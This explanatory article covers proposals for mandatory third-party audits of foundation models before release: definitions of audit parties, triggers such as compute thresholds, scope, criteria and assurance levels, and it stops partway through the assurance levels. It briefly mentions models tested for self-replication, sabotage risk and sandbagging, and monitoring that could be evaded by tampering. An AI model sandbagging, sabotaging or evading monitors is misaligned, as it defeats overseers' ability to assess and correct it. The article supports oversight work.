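# Mandatory third-party audits of foundation models before release

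## Foundation models, audits and where the proposal came from

A proposed law would require third-party audits of foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, before release. A developer could not put a new model on the market until an independent outside body had examined it. In the strict form of the proposal, the model would also have to pass. Policy researchers pressed for such a rule in 2023, when the US government asked the public how it should hold AI companies to account. Illinois has since passed a law requiring annual outside audits, starting in 2028. A law can require an audit and still let the company sell the model whatever the auditor concludes.

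### Foundation models and how they reach users

A developer trains a foundation model on broad data, such as much of the text on the internet, and others can then adapt it to many tasks. The same model may summarise contracts, tutor children and write software, whereas earlier AI products usually needed a separate model for each job. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton put the cost of training the most capable models at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars (Stanford HAI, 2023). Companies pay this because so many products can use the same model. A customer with a special need can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

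Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to an input. Many developers keep the weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. A developer can also build the model into its own product, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Others publish the weights, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. A developer that keeps the weights private can correct or withdraw a faulty model after release, but one that publishes them cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. For models with published weights, a check before release is therefore the last one that can stop a faulty model from spreading.

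Stanford HAI gave the example of Khan Academy, an education charity whose AI tutor ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A flaw in GPT-4 could reach pupils who had never dealt with OpenAI. The institute wanted the government to monitor the supply chain of foundation models, as a US regulator does for cars so that it can recall a bad batch of brakes. For the same reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors at the developer, "upstream" of the products, where one repair improves many applications at once. They think a hospital or bank that uses the model still needs checks that fit its own setting, since nobody can test a general-purpose model against every use that customers will find for it.

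### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. In an early example, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model before their release to see how far they could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. Thornton, Schuett and colleagues (2023) cite this test in *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* and caution that if testers fail to draw out a harmful behaviour, that is some evidence that the model lacks it, but no guarantee. People must also decide separately what should follow from an evaluation's result, such as how much skill at hacking is too much.

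Verification is the narrower task of confirming whether a specific claim is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of a figure for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, and puts extra duties on its developer. A developer close to that threshold therefore has a reason to undercount. A verifier would compare the stated figure with records of the training run.

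An audit usually contains both activities and adds criteria and a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. Suppose a developer publishes a policy promising to test every new model for its usefulness in cyberattacks and to withhold any model that scores above a stated threshold. An auditor would read the test logs, rerun some of the tests, interview the staff who made the decision and state whether the developer had kept to its policy. A customer or regulator could rely on that statement without repeating the work.

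The word "audit" loses much of its meaning without agreed criteria. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) defines an AI audit as an evaluation of performance or process "against transparent criteria" and reserves the term for independent evaluations, although companies also speak of auditing themselves or hiring a contractor to do so. The accounting firm PwC had warned the US government that, without generally accepted standards, readers can learn little from the word "audit" about the amount and scope of the work or the qualifications of those who did it.

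### Checks before and after release

Thornton and colleagues wanted checks at several points in a model's life. Before training, a developer would predict the new model's capabilities from those of its predecessors and might then remove some training data, such as material on designing biological weapons. They regarded the period between training and release as the most important, because by then the model's capabilities are relatively clear and there is still time to delay its release, make it safer or keep it off the market.

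Checks after release are necessary because a model's abilities keep changing once the public has it. Users discover new ways of prompting it, customers fine-tune it, programmers connect it to tools that let it act on its own, and developers modify it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. A pre-market audit gives assurance about only one version of a model under the conditions of the test. A law that relied on it would also have to specify which later changes require a new audit.

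### Models that work before they reach the market

Product law usually imposes duties at the point of sale, which suits goods that go unused until then. AI developers, however, can use a new model internally as soon as training ends, and often do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as using a model to perform tasks and create value only within the organisation that made it. They argue that such a model can be riskier than the version on sale. Staff often use variants without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the developer may let the model change code or start training runs, which no outside customer could do. Regulators also have less information, because internal use produces no customer complaints or press reviews.

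In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and said it had no current plans to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Three months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that people at both Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to sell. An audit triggered by a planned release would miss Model 2, and it could miss the most dangerous models because their developers had judged them unfit for release.

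Lawmakers can define release broadly. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company places a model on the EU market when it first makes it available there, whether through an API, a download or a finished application. The Commission also counts some internal use, where the model is essential for providing a service to others or affects people's rights. It is less clear whether this covers a model that only helps engineers build its successor, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls the law's reach into such use one of the most challenging questions about the statute.

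Another option is to assess models independently of their release to the market. In February 2026 METR, a nonprofit that grew out of ARC's testing team, began a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored them. The date of the exercise determined which models METR saw, whether or not a release was planned. However, participation was voluntary, and the exercise gave nobody the power to stop a model.

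### The proposal in 2023 and 2024

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published 34 questions about how to hold AI developers to account. It received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals. Industry sent nearly half of the roughly 175 comments from organisations.

In one comment, Thornton and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, asked the government to require developers of foundation models to undergo third-party audits before and after deployment. The audits would cover both the model and the company's governance, meaning how it manages risk and makes decisions. Thornton and colleagues argued that internal checks are necessary but insufficient, because a company's interests can diverge from the public's. They added that even the developers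 had limited knowledge of what their models could do, and that a single company may lack the range of expertise to find out.

In addition to the audit requirement, the GovAI authors asked that audit findings inform the decision to deploy, and that the government have the authority to prevent the deployment of a sufficiently harmful model or to pause its training. They did not expect the audit alone to block a release. They listed the audit requirement among the things to do "soon", after the immediate tasks of supporting standards and building secure ways for researchers to access the models. As evidence of support, they cited a survey by GovAI researchers in which 98% of AI governance experts favoured third-party model audits. However, the survey was about good practice at AI companies, and experts could favour audits as good practice without wanting the law to require them.

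Stanford HAI, responding to the same request, instead asked for public evaluations with openly disclosed methods, arguing that outsiders cannot govern models without being able to see how they work. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) records a disagreement between developers. Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, while OpenAI preferred voluntary commitments on testing before deployment.

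The strict form of the proposal appeared in December 2023, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale*. The institute, a British research body, had interviewed 20 experts and studied how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medical products. It recommended an approval process for foundation models that included a mandatory third-party audit. Developers would have to show that a model was safe enough to be approved before they could sell it. The institute wanted approval to cover the model as well as the finished application, because a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products built on it. It acknowledged that high compliance costs could reduce the number of developers and favour the largest companies, and that a regulator that had to rely on industry for expertise might become too close to it.

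NTIA answered the comments in March 2024 with the report, of which Goodman was the principal author. It recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk classes of models and systems "as needed", in some cases both before release and continuously afterwards. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) reported that Alan Davidson, who headed NTIA, compared the idea with the financial audits of public companies. The recommendation was looser than either of the earlier requests. Agencies would decide which models counted as high-risk, and some agencies would first have needed new powers from Congress. Goodman also conceded that auditing every high-risk system might not yet be feasible, because there were too few mature methods and auditors, and that any requirement might have to be delayed.

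### The main arguments

The case for outside audits rests partly on incentives. A developer that assesses its own model also decides when to sell it, and loses revenue and market position with every week of delay. Brundage and colleagues describe how managers may push safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. An outsider with no stake in the launch does not have that motive. Outsiders can also find problems that the developer missed. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States, which identified safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The institutes could not block a release, so their tests support outside scrutiny in general more than they support a legal requirement to pass an audit before release.

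Opponents object to the cost, the delay and the state of audit methods. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is little for a company spending a hundred million dollars to train a model, but a lot for a small firm. The estimate covers AI audits in general, and a deep examination of a leading model would probably cost more and take longer. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected that companies would hire auditors and lawyers with money that should go to engineers. Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster.

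Some supporters of mandatory audits share the objection about methods. Thornton and colleagues, who wanted the audits, wrote in 2023 that there were no established criteria for them and that only a few people could carry them out. A compulsory audit against weak criteria could do harm by certifying a risky model. Goodman replied that auditors and standards would develop faster once a legal requirement created demand for them.

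## First-party, second-party and third-party audits

A law that requires third-party audits must define "third party", a term that writers on auditing use in two incompatible ways. International standards classify assessors by their interest in what they assess, while writers on AI accountability usually classify them by whether they have a contract with the developer. A firm that a developer hires to test its model can therefore be a third party under the standards and a second party in the accountability literature.

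### The meaning in international standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write the vocabulary that certifiers and testing laboratories use in many industries. Their standard ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), calls an assessment first-party when the organisation that provides a product, or is itself under examination, carries it out. An assessment is second-party when the assessor has a "user interest", as a customer does, and third-party when the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A bank examining a developer before buying access to its model would be a second party, and a certification firm examining the same developer would be a third party.

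The standard warns against confusing these labels with the legal parties to a contract. An outside consultant who performs a company's internal audit under that company's control is doing first-party work. ISO/IEC 17000 defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. The definition does not mention payment, so a certifier can charge its client a fee and remain a third party, provided the client does not control it. Impartiality is defined separately, as objectivity about the outcome. The definition of a third party requires only independence, so a certifier that feared losing a client might qualify without being impartial.

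A companion standard, ISO 19011, gives guidance on how to conduct audits. The draft of its next edition, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), classifies audits by customers and others with an interest in the organisation as second-party, and audits by independent bodies such as certifiers and government agencies as third-party. ISO/IEC 17000, however, lists regulators that protect consumers among the representatives of users, which makes their inspections second-party. A state agency's inspection of an AI developer could therefore be classified either way under ISO's documents.

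### The meaning in AI accountability research

For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved auditing algorithms, collected 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leading figures. They call an audit first-party if an internal team does it, second-party if a contractor does, and third-party if the auditors are researchers or organisations with no contractual relationship to the company they examine. They therefore listed an AI ethics lead at the accounting firm Deloitte as a second-party auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the EU, uses these terms the same way and counts all of the "big four" accounting firms as second-party auditors. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, include accounting firms among those that could conduct third-party audits, along with law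 firms, security testers and government bodies.

Accountability researchers also differ among themselves on these definitions. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which Raji co-wrote in the same year as *Who Audits the Auditors?*, uses definitions closer to ISO's. It defines a second party as the other side of a contract, such as a government agency checking software that it is buying, and a third party as an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit. Its example of a third party is Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. By the definition in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, that was a second-party audit. *Outsider Oversight* separately classes oversight as internal if the overseer works for the company or has a contract with it, and external otherwise, so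 by its definitions the Myanmar assessment was both a third-party audit and internal oversight.

Developers use the label "third-party" even more loosely. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described the company's third-party evaluations. Ahmad included testers whom OpenAI recruits through its own Red Teaming Network, specialist assessments by bodies such as government institutes, and outside research that OpenAI funds or joins. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes third-party assessments as a complement to internal teams, for use "where appropriate", and the developer decides when that is.

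An audit of hiring software led to a dispute over the term "third-party". The company pymetrics, which sold a system for screening job candidates, paid two researchers, Wilson and Mislove, to audit it. They examined the code, tested the system on deliberately biased data, and published the results in a peer-reviewed paper with several pymetrics employees as co-authors. When pymetrics advertised a "third-party audit", members of the research community objected in an open letter. Costanza-Chock and colleagues class the audit as second-party because the auditors were contractors. Under ISO/IEC 17000, the classification would depend on whether pymetrics had control. According to Raji and colleagues, the auditors called their method a "cooperative audit" and let pymetrics help frame the questions. If that amounted to control, the audit was first-party; otherwise it was third-party, as pymetrics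 had advertised.

Lawmakers who require a "third-party audit" without defining the term leave the same argument to the courts. Under the ISO meaning, a developer could choose and pay its own auditor and still comply. The stricter accountability meaning is hard to apply because an auditor who wants to see a developer's weights or internal records will have to sign something first, even if only a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically grant such access through individually negotiated contracts. A rule that disqualified everyone with a contract would leave the audit to people who can see only public information, unless the law gave them a right of access.

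### Four questions in place of the label

Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes in other fields, from organic food to nursing homes, and classed ten of them as third-party. The audited company chooses and pays the auditor in six of these, including audits of company accounts and testing of children's products, while a regulator does both in the other four. Raji and colleagues warn that if the company also determines the auditor's scope and access, and the findings have few consequences, a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a first-party one.

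Their warning is a reason to replace the label with four questions about the arrangement: who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, and who controls publication. The table gives the answers for six kinds of assessor. A red team attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A notified body is an organisation that an EU country designates to check products before sale. EU law uses notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems but does not require them for foundation models.

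| Assessor | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Who sets the scope? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Hired evaluator | Developer | Developer | The two sides, by contract | The two sides, by contract |
| Government institute testing by voluntary agreement | Developer and institute, by consent | Government | Institute, within the access it obtains | The two sides, by agreement |
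| EU notified body | Developer, from the designated bodies | Developer | EU law | Notified body tells the authorities its decision; the full report is confidential |
| Auditor required by Illinois | Developer, with a ban on financial ties | Developer, whatever the result | State law | Developer, which must publish the report but may redact it |
| Academic using the public API | The academic | University or grant | The academic | The academic |

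The developer contracts with and pays the hired evaluator, the notified body and the Illinois auditor, so all three are second parties under the accountability definition. A developer can negotiate with a hired evaluator over which risks to leave out, but it cannot do so in Illinois, where the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report on the developer's compliance, any material deviations and its internal controls. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act and its own published safety framework. The audit provision does not require the auditor to judge whether a particular model is safe enough to sell, and the developer does not have to wait for the report before releasing a model. A notified body's refusal has more force, because a company that needs the certificate cannot lawfully sell without it.

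A developer can also select an auditor that someone else pays. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, donors have covered part of the cost of outside assessments so far, but their money is unpredictable and too little for a larger system. An evaluator funded by donations does not depend on the developer for fees, but it still needs the developer's invitation to see anything confidential. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor may believe its future access depends on favourable findings, even if its pay does not.

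Government institutes are in a similar position. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sets its own testing priorities, which include chemical and biological misuse, hacking, effects on society and the ability of AI agents to act autonomously. It is publicly funded and so financially independent of the companies, but it has no legal power to demand access and can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, and they make no exception for government testers.

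Wording that sounds strict can leave all four questions open. New York City passed a law in 2021 on automated hiring tools, and even Costanza-Chock and colleagues, whose own definition excludes contractors, describe it as requiring third-party audits. The city council's proposal called for "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", but Raji and colleagues complained that it left unclear how that auditor would be selected or vetted. They found the opposite problem in the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, which explicitly settled two of the questions by defining independent auditors as ones whom the platform chooses and pays.

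### What each assessor sees and misses

Assessors with the most access to a model tend to be those the public has least reason to believe. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) describes this as a trade-off between access and credibility, after reviewing, by Bogen's estimate, "probably like hundreds" of assessment efforts. Bogen classifies these efforts by independence (low, moderate or high) instead of by party. The moderate group includes both outside contractors and internal risk teams that did not build the model.

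A company's own staff can see almost everything and act on it early. Bogen points out that an internal red team can explore widely before release. Internal review sometimes stops a product. In a case that made headlines in 2018, Amazon abandoned a planned hiring algorithm after its own reviewers found that it discriminated against women. But Costanza-Chock and colleagues treat this case as an exception, since companies seldom publish such findings or reveal whether anyone acted on them.

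Managers can also overrule or silence their own experts. Raji and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of researchers who had criticised large language models, which later became central to the company's product plans, and reports that Facebook had suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Less deliberately, they add, internal teams tend to test for what worries customers and regulators. A company that sells software to the police therefore pays more attention to the officers using it than to the people they police, whom an outsider might think to ask. Brundage and colleagues conclude that even an internal audit department partly separate from the product teams is not independent enough to give credible assurance on its own.

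Unaffiliated outsiders choose their own questions, and that freedom has produced some of the best-known findings. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, found that a commercial system for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, despite its public funding and technical skill, had tested face recognition regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups before Gender Shades, an outside audit, drew attention to the problem. Raji and colleagues write that the institute had missed that Asian and African American people were misidentified at up to 100 times the rate for white men.

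Those successes concern harms that show up in a system's outputs. An academic with the public API cannot examine an unreleased model, the training process or how managers decided to approve a launch. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argued in a comment on draft EU rules that API testing alone cannot identify some large-scale risks, and that access to weights and infrastructure is particularly important for detecting them. Bogen adds that outsiders may be unable to check whether the data a company provides is accurate.

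Outsiders also work at legal risk. Raji and colleagues recount that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist demand to New York University researchers studying how it delivered advertisements, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Many speakers at the Stanford HAI workshop wanted "safe harbours", legal protections for people who test AI systems in good faith. An academic who uses an API normally accepts the developer's terms of service, which are a contract, so a definition that allows third parties no contract at all would exclude that academic if read literally.

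Contractors fall between first-party and third-party auditors. Wilson and Mislove could inspect the code at pymetrics, which ProPublica could not have done. The auditing firm ORCAA studied documents and interviewed people inside and outside HireVue, another seller of hiring software. HireVue made readers sign a confidentiality agreement to see the report, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results. In such a case, the public has little way to tell whether the auditor did careful work.

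A client can also limit what a contractor learns. Raji and colleagues cite a study of monitoring by the accounting firm PwC, whose audits omitted several major violations. The study's author attributed this partly to managers screening information and interviews before the auditors got to them. An AI developer could do the same by supplying only selected test logs. Outsiders often cannot judge how much this happens, because the contracts are confidential and, as Brundage and colleagues report, developers sometimes do not even name the evaluator.

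### Generating facts and analysing evidence

The party labels and the four questions all concern the relationship between assessor and developer. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, instead distinguished assessors by the work they do, in notes on third-party risk assessment posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. Some generate facts, for example by testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack or by trying to break into the developer's computers. Others analyse existing evidence and judge what it implies about risk, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

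Shlegeris thinks the two jobs need different skills and sees no obvious reason for one organisation to do both. He expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the relevant facts, with the company reporting the rest, and he finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* and other widely cited papers combine the jobs. Brundage and his co-authors combine them because separate assessments could leave a risk that neither covers. They want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole conclusion, hire specialists where necessary and see the results of any security tests that the company commissions separately. The positions are compatible if different organisations do the testing and the analysis, and the analyst can order a test when the company's evidence seems weak.

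Readers also need to know how much of the evidence an assessor has withheld. Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, for a report whose conclusion depends on facts that it does not state. The missing facts may be the company's secrets, as in METR's review for Anthropic, or the assessor's own, as in the dangerous-capability tests by METR and UK AISI. There can be good reasons for this secrecy. Brundage and colleagues note that the questions and answers in a biosecurity test may themselves be too dangerous to publish, and a developer that obtained them could train its model to pass. The reader must then trust the assessor's judgement, so it matters more who chose and paid the assessor.

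An analyst who uses only public evidence avoids that problem but must decide how to score a company that discloses little. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers on safety, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had published little about it. Shlegeris reports that some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible to them. A more generous guess, however, would have given any company with unusually weak security a reason to hide it. An auditor with a legal right to see a company's records would not have to guess about its security.

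The three-way division only partly passes this test, because both kinds of work, generating facts and analysing them, occur at every distance from the developer. A company's own staff run tests, and its risk committee weighs the results. Among outsiders with privileged access, security testers generate facts and reviewers such as METR analyse them. Among those with no special access, a US government institute tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while AI Lab Watch relied on what companies had published. A reader can infer something about an assessor's motives from the label "third-party", but not where the evidence came from.

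A third party's conclusion can rest entirely on facts that the developer supplied. If the developer ran a weak test of its model's hacking ability, even an honest and fully independent analyst could wrongly conclude from the results that the model was harmless. Sometimes the roles are reversed, and a government institute runs the tests while the developer alone decides whether the results justify a release. A law on pre-market audits would have to specify which tests the auditor must run or repeat, and whose reading of the results determines whether the model can go on sale.

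## How an audit before release would run

An audit before release would have six stages. A trigger in the law determines who needs an audit and when. The auditor then needs a scope and criteria before gathering evidence and reporting findings. Somebody must use those findings to reach a verdict, which lasts until a change in the model or the company requires a renewal. So far, lawmakers have concentrated on the trigger and researchers on the evidence.

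### The trigger

Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the law's duties apply only to developers that have exceeded that threshold and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

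Training compute may no longer be a reliable way to identify the most capable models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

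Developers train a model first on text and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. A compute figure that left out the second stage would look artificially low, but *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, confirmed that Anthropic's figure includes it. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter on the post thought that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The figure also covers single training runs. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the article by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that Kaplan called compute still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and for generating training data. A regulator would have to specify whether the computation an older model uses to produce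 data counts towards the new model's total.

A rule that applied the 10^26 compute threshold to each model separately would have exempted most of the 2026 Claude releases. SB 53 also classifies developers, and anyone who has trained one frontier model is a frontier developer. An audit law could use that status to cover all of a company's later models, however little compute they used. This works as long as every leading company trains at least one model above the threshold, but Kaplan expects that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without doing so.

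California has a procedure for correcting the threshold, which requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives the aim of covering developers "who are themselves at the frontier". Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers. That would help for a time, but better algorithms would erode this threshold too, and it would also cover models well behind the leaders.

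Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue threshold spares small firms an audit they may not be able to afford. But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A start-up with rich investors and no customers could train a very capable model and stay exempt.

A capability threshold is based on the danger itself but is harder to measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Because developers know it before reinforcement learning starts, it could give an auditor early notice of a strong model.

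However, using loss alone to trigger audits would select the wrong models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 was barely lower at 0.902. On Anthropic's index of combined test results, those three scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A threshold between 0.876 and 0.902 would have required an audit of GPT-4.5 but not of the stronger o3. Developers could also make a model's loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for low loss.

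Kaplan considers an index of the finished model's abilities harder to manipulate, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor might catch the lie. But someone would then have to test each model to decide whether it needs an audit, and the test conditions would have to be the same for every model. Anthropic's own comparison didn't meet that requirement, because it ran Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

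Brundage and colleagues define a frontier model as a general-purpose model no more than a year behind the state of the art. They suggest that the most advanced group might consist of companies that, within the past year, produced a system within three months of the best at the time. This relative definition keeps up with progress without amendment, though a company near the edge may not know whether it qualifies until rivals publish their results. The thresholds could be combined. A developer whose estimated compute exceeded a low threshold would have to notify the regulator and book an auditor, and a short capability test after training would determine how deep the audit goes.

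The law must also name the event that starts the audit. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for its best released model. Anthropic was already using the stronger model internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that companies wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI capabilities research. If the audit started when training ended, auditors could run their first tests during those days, whether or not the company planned a release.

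### The scope

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) divides the work into three layers. A governance audit examines how the company manages risk, keeps records and assigns responsibility. A model audit, done after training and before release, examines properties of the model such as its performance, robustness to unusual inputs and truthfulness. An application audit examines whether a product built on the model is legal and how it affects users over time. Each layer informs the others. For example, if a model audit finds that a model invents medical references, the auditor of a hospital chatbot built on it knows to check for them.

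An audit before release can cover the first two layers. It can cover the third only for products that the developer launches with the model, because other companies will not have built theirs yet.

Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should draw conclusions about the whole company. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined and wrong about the company's risk. The auditor may examine the best-behaved model while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company. The developer may change a filter or add a tool after the test, so the version on sale behaves differently. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that chains many small steps. A company may also protect its public API well but leave the weights open to theft, and a thief could then run the model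 without its safeguards.

The auditor would examine three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and the way the company makes decisions. Hardware is included partly because companies may use models internally. An auditor who can account for the company's computing power can ask about any unexplained use, and may find a training run or an internal deployment that nobody had mentioned.

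The findings of a company-wide audit are harder to connect to a particular release. Suppose an auditor finds poor security at a data centre just before the company launches a small, cheap model. Holding back that model would not protect the more dangerous weights stored in the same building. An audit of a single model gives a regulator a clearer decision, but that model may not be the one that poses the greater risk. The law could specify which company-wide failings block a launch, such as inadequate protection of the new model's weights, and which lead to a separate order to fix them.

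### The criteria

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge a company against its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They want audits to cover at least four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security failures, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. By their reading in January 2026, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models fully includes the first three. They read the California and New York laws as leaving out the fourth entirely, so an auditor who applied only those state laws could pass a chatbot that encouraged self-harm.

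Even with a complete list of risks, an auditor would still need to know how much risk is too much. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argued in September 2026 that the science of risk is too immature for pass-or-fail auditing. A pass mark makes sense only if test scores predict harm in the world and experts roughly agree on where the danger begins. The survey of current practice by Brundage and colleagues contains evidence for Cotra's view. Some benchmarks are of poor quality or measure something other than what they claim to, and models may have seen the questions in training. Red-teaming results depend on the attackers' skill. Companies and evaluators usually do not publish a substantive account of how a given ability would lead to harm.

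The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has published a related argument that access is not the same as evidence. An auditor may see everything in a company and still not know what it implies. For example, METR had extensive access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to put it together. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outside readers could not try to interpret it themselves.

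Supporters of audits can reply that an auditor can be useful without judging whether a model is safe. Even without a settled science of risk, an auditor can check specific claims, such as that the company tested the final version or that a named committee approved the launch.

This answers the objection only in part, because a company can pass by promising little. If its policy sets a generous limit for hacking ability, or omits the subject, an auditor can confirm that the company followed the policy without having restrained it at all. A law could narrow the gap by requiring every policy to cover certain risks, use certain kinds of test, and state in advance what result would stop a release. The auditor would then judge the company's conduct, which can be verified, and the limits themselves would remain a political and scientific choice open to revision. Cotra's objection still applies to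 any certificate that calls a model safe.

### The evidence, from AAL-1 to AAL-4

Readers can rely more on an audit when the auditor accepted less without checking it. Brundage and colleagues grade this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe confidence in the findings, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

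At AAL-1, which provides limited assurance, an auditor spends between a few weeks and a few months on one system. The auditor tests several versions through the API, can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and sees a limited selection of internal documents. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. The auditor largely takes the company's word on how it trained the model and whether staff follow the documents. The audit may miss abilities that only a skilled tester could draw out, undisclosed models, and deliberate concealment. AAL-1 is feasible now, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples.

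AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months at least and relies mainly on evidence that the auditor gathers directly. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads release checklists and records of decisions, interviews staff from several departments and confirms that the model under test is the one customers receive. The auditor also checks for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. An audit at this level can expose carelessness and selective reporting of favourable results. It still depends on the samples being typical and the company not actively deceiving the auditor, so a secret training run could go unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical in early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

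Under AAL-3 (high assurance), the lead auditor stays for years and may examine any model, process or decision. Automated monitoring tracks the models' behaviour and the use of computing power, so a large undisclosed training run would show up. The auditor follows major decisions as managers make them. This level still assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one of the auditors involved is honest and competent. A company could still evade detection by tampering with the monitoring equipment. Brundage and colleagues called this level very difficult to achieve at the time of writing, but gave early 2027 as a possible date if large investments began soon.

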